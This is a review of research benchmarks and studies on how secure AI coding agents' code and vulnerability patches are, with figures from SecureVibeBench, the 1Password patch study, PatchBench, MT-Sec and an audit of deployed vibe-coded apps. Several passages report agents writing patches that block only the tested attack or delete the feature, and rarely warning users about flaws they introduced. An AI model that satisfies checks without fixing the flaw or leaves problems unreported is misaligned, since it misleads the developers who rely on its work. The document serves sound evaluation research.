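Neither benchmark tests the obvious remedy, which is to have the agent write the feature and then audit it. The 67% from CWE-bench can't simply be applied to that audit, because researchers planted the benchmark's flaws. The flaws that remain in an agent's own code may be the ones it is least likely to notice.

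## What tests for known flaws leave out

Repeating a task makes a score more precise, but it can't correct for flaws that the tests miss. Suppose an agent's code passes every security test on 40% of tasks, but a quarter of those passing solutions have a flaw that nobody tested for. The true rate of secure solutions is 30%, but running each task a hundred times would still give a score of about 40%.

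### New flaws that the tests don't look for

Most benchmarks test the agent's code only for the vulnerability the task is based on, so code that avoids that flaw but introduces another still passes. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds a second check to catch some of these cases.

SecureVibeBench takes its 105 tasks from memory flaws in 41 C and C++ projects. SusVibes starts from the version of a project just before a repair, which can be long after the flaw appeared. SecureVibeBench goes back to the change that introduced the flaw and gives the agent the same task the developer had then. A program suggests candidate changes from the project's history, and the researchers run a known attack on each. The attack has to fail before the change, succeed after it and fail again after the repair. Only 254 of the original 4,993 vulnerabilities got through this step, and later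 checks cut them to 105.

The agent's code must behave like the developer's version in the functional tests and resist the known attack. Semgrep, a static scanner with more than 2,400 rules, then checks the project. If the agent's changes trigger a new alert, the code counts as "suspicious" rather than secure.

The best agent, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote working code on 46.7% of tasks and code that was both correct and secure on 23.8%. With one run per agent, the 23.8% figure has a total standard error of about 4 percentage points.

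On average, the 15 combinations of model and harness wrote correct and secure code on 11.6% of tasks. On another 4.9%, the code worked and resisted the known attack but triggered a new alert from the scanner. Without the scanner, the average would have been 16.5%, so the scanner turned about three in ten apparent successes into failures.

Many of those failures were false alarms. Chen and colleagues read 120 of the flagged programs and judged 11.4% vulnerable, 39.0% risky under certain conditions and 49.6% harmless. If the same shares apply to all the alerts, real problems account for between 0.6 and 2.5 of the 4.9 points, depending on whether the conditional risks are counted. Some alerts were also triggered by the requested feature itself, whether an agent or a developer wrote it. Comparing the agent's code with the developer's version, instead of with the project before the change, cut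 the suspicious share to 2.6%.

The second check therefore changed the average by a few points at most, which is reassuring only for flaws that a scanner can recognize. The alerts covered 16 CWEs, compared with 11 among the tasks' own vulnerabilities, but a scanner usually can't tell, for example, which users should be allowed to delete a project.

### Repairs that stop only the attack in the tests

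A repair can block the attack used in the tests and leave the rest of the flaw in place. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the security company 1Password, tested two agents on six serious vulnerabilities. All six became public between March and May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have trained on the repairs. Each real repair changed several files, functions or code paths.

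*AI patches fail to fix flaws, 1Password study finds* (Tarre, 2026) describes a study in which Codex with ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.8 wrote their own patches for vulnerabilities, following instructions that varied in completeness and correctness. Both models then graded every patch. The researchers excluded attempts in which the agent seemed to have looked up the real repair, leaving 6,080 patches. Of these, 26.0% fully fixed the vulnerability without changing the software's intended behaviour, while 53.9% failed to fix it, added a new one, or both. The remaining 20% fixed it but changed the software's behaviour.

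The number of attempts makes these figures look more certain than they are. With 6,080 patches, run-to-run noise in the 26.0% is at most 0.6 points. But there were only six vulnerabilities, and if every attempt at a given vulnerability had the same result, the task-sampling error would be 18 points. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that results did vary greatly between vulnerabilities. The researchers also deliberately chose complex cases, so the 26.0% doesn't apply to simple repairs.

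*Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (flyingpenguin, 2026) points out that, according to the paper itself, the grading system missed most of the defects it was meant to catch. Missed defects would make the 26.0% figure too high.

Other problems would make it too low. *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler, 2026) cites a review by the security company Trail of Bits, which found that some prompts included instructions to apply the wrong fix or not to test. In that review, 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the supplied attack. Trail of Bits has an interest in the result too. *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) notes that the company was OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, and 1Password had criticized two patches from that project.

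The 86% and 26% figures measure different things. Blocking one attack is the minimum for a repair, so at most 86% of those patches were complete.

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, give better evidence of how much a single attack misses. They collected 112 bugs from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust. For each bug, they checked whether the agent's patch stopped the crash, passed the project's older tests, and passed the tests the developers added with the real fix.

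One bug made PHP, a programming language, crash on the command `range(9.9, [])`. The developers fixed how PHP classifies inputs as numbers or text. A cruder patch could reject unusual inputs with an error. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's older tests, but the cruder one also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is supposed to accept, and only the developers' new test catches that mistake.

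| Model in the OpenCode harness | Crash stopped | Passed older tests | Passed developers' new tests | Crash-stopping patches that failed the new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

A third of Opus 4.7's apparent repairs failed the new tests. Pogorelec (2026) observes in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* that a leaderboard that checks only for the crash would count all of them as successes. Nearly every patch passed the older tests, so those are little help.

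Extra information can also help an agent more with the easier check, stopping the crash, than with the harder one, passing the developers' tests. When Sonnet 4.0 received a short Go program that triggered each bug, it stopped the crash on 95.2% of the 62 Go bugs, up from 69.4%. Its score on the developers' tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%.

Failing a developer's test doesn't prove that a patch is wrong. Some tests may pass only one solution, as the strictest ones in SusVibes did. Le and colleagues treat their tests as evidence of what the developers intended, not as proof of correctness, so some of the 33 patches counted in the 32.7% may be valid. Each model ran only once, but the gap between the two checks is nearly 30 points for the best model, too large to be run-to-run noise.

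In PatchBench, Shen and colleagues tested patches for 213 repair tasks against the original attack, related attacks and harmless inputs. The best agent solved 59% of the tasks. Some failed patches blocked only the exact route in the crash report. Others deleted the dangerous operation along with the feature that needed it, or rejected valid inputs. One prevented a memory overflow but changed the number of faces in the 3D model that the program returned.

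CWE-bench's designers added more attacks when they found that an incomplete repair had passed. People can also catch such patches by reading them, but that leaves less time for repeated runs. For *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), Team Atlanta reviewed patches for 63 vulnerabilities by hand and ran each configuration only once because of the effort involved.

Benchmarks of new code have the same weakness. SecRepoBench, for example, tests security with inputs that crashed the original program, and an agent's code could withstand those inputs but crash on slightly different ones.

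### Insecure code elsewhere in the project

An agent's score also depends on code it didn't write. When similar code in the same C or C++ project was insecure, the five agents that Sun and colleagues tested wrote secure code 25 to 49 percentage points less often (35.4 on average).

To build the 20 pairs of tasks, the researchers started with the memory flaws in CyberGym and kept the 804 whose repair changed a single function. They found similar enough code elsewhere in the project for 253 of these and reviewed about 50 by hand. They also ran the known attack on both versions of each project, with and without the real repair, to confirm that their edits to the similar code hadn't removed the original flaw or opened another route to it.

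In one task, the missing code needed a check that a program stays within a block of memory. GPT-5.6 Sol read a similar file, copied the check when that file had one and left it out when it didn't.

The size of the effect depended on how the request was worded. Telling agents to follow the project's style widened the gap to between 39 and 55 points. Warning them about bugs in existing code, or giving a general security reminder, left a gap of 11 to 32 points. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in every attempt when the similar code was secure and in 68% when it wasn't. A benchmark that used only the secure versions would have given this agent a perfect score.

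Agents also rarely warned the user. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the possible flaw in its final message for 11.8% of its vulnerable programs, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

The 35-point gap doesn't apply to all programming. Fewer than a third of the 804 flaws had similar code elsewhere in the project. The experiment also had no functional tests, so any code that compiled and resisted the attack counted as a success, even if it didn't work.

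The same researchers' experiment with web services did include functional tests. Its 96 tasks combine 24 services with four frameworks, and each agent attempted every task three times. Agents' results with secure and insecure neighbouring services differed by an average of only 7.8 points. Sun and colleagues suggest that agents copy more when they need the surrounding code to complete the task. Differences in the flaws and grading methods between the experiments may also contribute.

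Benchmarks built from real projects include realistic surrounding code, but only one version of it. A company could therefore get worse results than the score suggests if its code is full of old mistakes, and better results if its code is carefully written.

### Requests spread over several turns

Most benchmarks give the agent its whole task at once, but developers often add to or change a request as they go. In *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*, Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025) tested the difference with a benchmark called MT-Sec. They used GPT-4o to turn each of 792 tasks from SECODEPLT and BaxBench into three conversations of three requests, giving 2,376 conversations.

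In one original task, the model must write a function that runs a user's command with any arguments. In the "expansion" version, the user first asks for commands without arguments, then with one argument, then with any number. In the "editing" version, the user first asks for a fixed command and later changes the request. In the "refactoring" version, the user also asks the model to reorganize its code during the conversation. All three end with the same goal as the original, so the original tests can grade the final code. Three reviewers checked the conversations, and the researchers rewrote the faulty ones.

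| Correct and secure | One request | Expansion | Editing | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, no harness | 51.9% | 30.8% | 41.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5, no harness | 51.4% | 34.9% | 40.0% | 44.3% |
| GPT-5 in Codex | 50.1% | 29.0% | 35.6% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5 in OpenHands | 52.5% | 27.2% | 35.1% | 40.3% |
| GPT-5 in Aider | 53.0% | 25.7% | 38.8% | 43.0% |

Rawal and colleagues report a drop of 20 to 27 percentage points. Among the strongest systems, only expansion conversations produced drops that large, and GPT-5 without a harness lost just 16.5 points even in those. The systems in the table lost between 4 and 12 points on refactoring.

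Longer prompts don't explain the drop. In a control experiment that replaced the first two requests with unrelated tasks, o4-mini scored 58%, close to its 56.8% with a single request. It scored only 38.7% in expansion conversations.

Most of the successes were lost because the programs no longer worked. GPT-5 in Aider produced working but vulnerable code on 14.8% of tasks, both for single requests and for expansion. But much less of its code worked under expansion, so the vulnerable share of working code rose from 22% to 37%. Expansion may have made the code less secure, or the tasks on which the code still worked may have been the ones with flaws that were harder to avoid.

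These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle conversations better. The simulated user also approved every action and never answered a question, whereas a real developer might notice a problem between requests. But real projects can involve far more than three requests.

### Flaws in deployed applications

No benchmark shows which flaws reach the public. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) examined software already online. The researchers searched GitHub for traces of Claude Code and Lovable, a service that builds applications from descriptions. They kept projects in which AI made the first commit and accounted for at least 90% of both the commits and the lines of code. Of these 9,041 applications, 984 were web applications with a working public address, and the researchers chose 200 of those at random.

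Two agents, each with two sets of security instructions, audited every application and produced 11,150 raw reports. Removing duplicates and testing whether an attacker could exploit each flaw left 1,287 candidates. Two of the researchers reviewed these and confirmed 1,186. Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one confirmed vulnerability. As an estimate for the 984 applications, that percentage has a sampling margin of about 4 points either way.

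| OWASP category | Share of flaws | Applications affected |
|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | 28.6% | 64.0% |
| Injection | 16.8% | 54.0% |
| Authentication failures | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| Cryptographic failures | 9.4% | 36.5% |
| Security misconfiguration | 9.1% | 36.5% |
| Supply chain failures | 6.2% | 28.0% |
| Logging failures | 5.4% | 28.5% |
| Three other categories | 9.7% | 6.0–25.0% each |

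The benchmarks contain a different mix of flaws from the audit. Injection makes up 17% of the audited flaws, but the Agent Security League classifies 39% of its tasks as injection, and the share in A.S.E is 73% if cross-site scripting is included, as it is in OWASP's classification. The only kind of access-control flaw in A.S.E is path traversal, while most of those in the audit came from missing or incomplete checks on what a user may do. Misconfiguration accounts for 9% of the audited flaws, but the League has so few misconfiguration tasks that reweighting its results to match the audit would not help. SecureVibeBench and SecRepoBench test C and C++ code for memory flaws, which rarely arise in web applications written mainly in JavaScript and TypeScript.

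Some of the audited flaws could not arise in a benchmark that makes a single request. Deng and colleagues traced 55.5% to security rules that the user never stated, a situation that SusVibes and LSCBench test. But another 28% came from how a project develops over time or from steps left to the user. In one application, the agent added an access check for new features but left 11 older functions unprotected. In another, it wrote a login page with a note to add password checking later, and the application went online without that check.

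The audit covers only open-source projects with traces of two tools, and it has no comparison group of applications written by people, so the 91% doesn't show that AI makes software less secure. The researchers counted flaws but not the places where an agent handled security correctly. Access control flaws may be the most common because agents handle access control badly, or because web applications need so many access checks. A benchmark can separate these explanations because its designers know how many chances the agent had to make each mistake.

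Benchmarks can also compare agents on the same work, which an audit of finished projects can't do. Deng and colleagues combined the two methods by restoring 70 projects to the point before a flaw appeared and asking agents to build the same feature again. They tested eight combinations of model, harness and prompt, three times each.

With a short prompt and the model GPT-5.6-Terra, the known flaw reappeared in 25.7% of runs. All 70 flaws had occurred in real applications, but those applications were built with other models or tools, and agents may introduce some of the flaws only occasionally. In 22% of the 560 combinations of flaw and setting, the flaw appeared in some of the three runs but not in others.

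Asking for code that was "ready for production" cut the rate to 11.0%. A detailed prompt with technical instructions raised it to 45.7%, apparently because the agent followed the instructions more literally and used less of its own judgement.
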